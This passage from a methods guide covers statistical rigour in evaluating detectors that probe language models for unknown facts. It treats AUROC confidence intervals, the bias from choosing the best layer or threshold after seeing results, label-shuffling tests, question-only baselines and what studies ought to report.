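Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. It was meant for medical imaging, but it applies to any score that ranks two groups. For an AUROC of *A*, with *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative items,

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}.

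*Q*₁ is the chance that two random positive items both score above one random negative item. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive item scores above two random negative ones. Hanley and McNeil showed that simple approximations usually suffice:

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*).

At an AUROC of 0.80, *A*² is 0.64, *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711. With 42 items in each class, as in the Bielik study, the formula gives

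SE = √[(0.16 + 41 × 0.027 + 41 × 0.071) / 1,764] = 0.049.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.10. With 400 items in each class, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval extends about 0.03 each way.

| Items in each class | AUROC near 0.50 | Near 0.80 | Near 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | ± 0.12 | ± 0.10 | ± 0.05 |
| 100 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.03 |
| 400 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.02 |

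The detector that scored 0.62 on famous people would have an interval of about 0.50 to 0.74 with 42 items per class, and 0.58 to 0.66 with 400. Only the larger set shows clearly that it does better than chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items, and adding items to only one class helps little. With 40 unknown and 400 known items, a score near 0.80 still has an interval of about ± 0.08.

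The formula gives a symmetric interval, which can be misleading close to 1.0 because the errors there are lopsided. It also treats the items as independent, but two questions about Jordan are not. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns of the same problem in medicine, where several lesions from one patient can make a score look more certain than it is. One remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling people, keeping each person's questions together.

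Comparing a detector with the question-only baseline can take many more items than measuring one method's score. Scoring the same questions with both methods helps, because their errors partly cancel. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUROC of 0.80. An improvement of 0.10 takes from 36 to 142 cases per group, and one of 0.02 takes from 909 to 3,709, depending on how closely the two tests' results are correlated and whether scores are continuous or fall into a few categories. With 400 items per class, a lead of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that the detector is better than the baseline.

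### Choosing the best layer afterwards

These intervals assume that the tester chose one detector before seeing the test results. Researchers often test many layers and report the best score instead, which will be above 0.5 by chance even if no layer contains any information.

With 42 items per class, a useless layer's score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.063. If 30 such layers gave independent scores, the best would exceed about 0.69 in 5% of studies. That threshold rises to about 0.70 if the researcher also accepts reversed scores, so that 0.3 counts as 0.7. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so these thresholds are only rough, but they are close to the 0.70 to 0.74 that Brzezinka found by shuffling labels. With 400 items per class, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

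Choosing a threshold on the test questions also inflates accuracy, though not AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a useless detector scores 84 questions, and the model knows the answers to half of them. If the researcher picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on those same questions, that accuracy will average about 57% instead of 50%.

Smaller technical choices can matter as much. Brzezinka capped the most extreme activations before measuring how concentrated the activity was. On the smallest model, the cap used in the study was the most favourable of four settings. The overall signal was fairly robust to this choice, since the best layer scored at least 0.89 on the entropy measure under every setting. But the choice of layer was not robust, because the layer reported in the study fell from 0.946 to between 0.51 and 0.78 under the other three settings.

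*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of selection in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer's apparent advantage over the final output became a disadvantage. Language models may behave differently, but the same procedure applies to them. The tester chooses the layer, threshold and settings on the training topics, then runs the test once.

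A tester who has already searched the test results can still estimate the raised chance level by shuffling the labels, as Brzezinka did. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used pairs of true and false statements and randomly swapped the labels within each pair. If *b* of *B* shuffled runs match or beat the real result, the *p*-value is (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*). If none of 200 runs does, it is 1/201, or about 0.005.

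*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has trained on a benchmark, subtracts a baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at each layer, then takes the maximum. It does this for the real data and for every shuffled run. The same method can be used with a question-only baseline, but shuffling reduces the baseline's accuracy to about chance, along with the probe's. If the real baseline is well above chance, the shuffled runs therefore don't show how far a probe would beat it using only the same information. The test is easiest to interpret when matching has already brought the baseline close to chance.

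### What to publish

The most important rule is to report a score for each contrast, not just a pooled score. The gap that Dubanowska and colleagues found between ReDeEP's pooled and single-task scores also appeared with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the detector scored 0.818 on three tasks combined but at most 0.668 on any one of them.

Each contrast should come with its interval, the number of people and questions, and the question-only score. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reported results for 22 detection methods alongside a text-only control that compared the wording of right and wrong answers. On HaluEval, where the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, the control scored 0.98. One of the paper's own probes scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

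Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method that scores within 0.05 of the control. The warning is useful, but a fixed margin doesn't suit every test set. A lead of 0.06 could easily be luck with 42 items per class but would be solid evidence with several thousand. An interval for the difference between the two scores is more informative.

A report should also include:

- the name and version of the model, and the date of testing
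- the exact questions, phrasings, sampled answers and labelling rule
- the number of candidate questions that each step removed
- results for the middle group and for refusals
- every layer, threshold and setting that the researchers tried

Many of the controls take very little computation. Counting tokens, training a letter-pattern classifier and shuffling labels need no new answers from the model. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers, with 1,000 items in each of two groups, would take seconds on a laptop for the simplest linear probes. Logistic probes, which Brzezinka used, take longer because each shuffle requires retraining. Brzezinka ran the whole Bielik study on a single workstation.

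Finding facts about famous people that the model lacks, and documenting the right answers, is the most expensive part. Labelling also adds to the cost. With 400 test questions per condition and 200 more for training, the illustration has 3,000 questions and needs 90,000 short answers. Generating them is easy with a small open model but could be expensive with a large commercial one. A tester with little money could drop the invented names first, since the table shows that they add the least.

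### What matching can spoil

Strict matching can leave a set of questions that nobody would ask. A strong model may know the high school of nearly every famous player, so the tester has to look for more trivial facts to find ones it doesn't know, such as who taught a player in the first year of school. If the model knows hardly any such facts, the type of fact again predicts the label. Balancing the types may then require a smaller set.

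Some names can't be matched. In Brzezinka's first set, a few major cities were single tokens in the smaller models' vocabulary, and no invented place name could be that short, so token count alone still separated famous from invented cities at 0.637. Removing those cities would have improved the match but also excluded some of the places people ask about most. It is usually better to keep them and report results with and without them.

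A name detector that scores 0.50 on the matched questions may still be a useful filter in ordinary use. To measure that, the tester can label a random sample of real user questions in the same way, without matching them, and report the detector's score on that sample separately.
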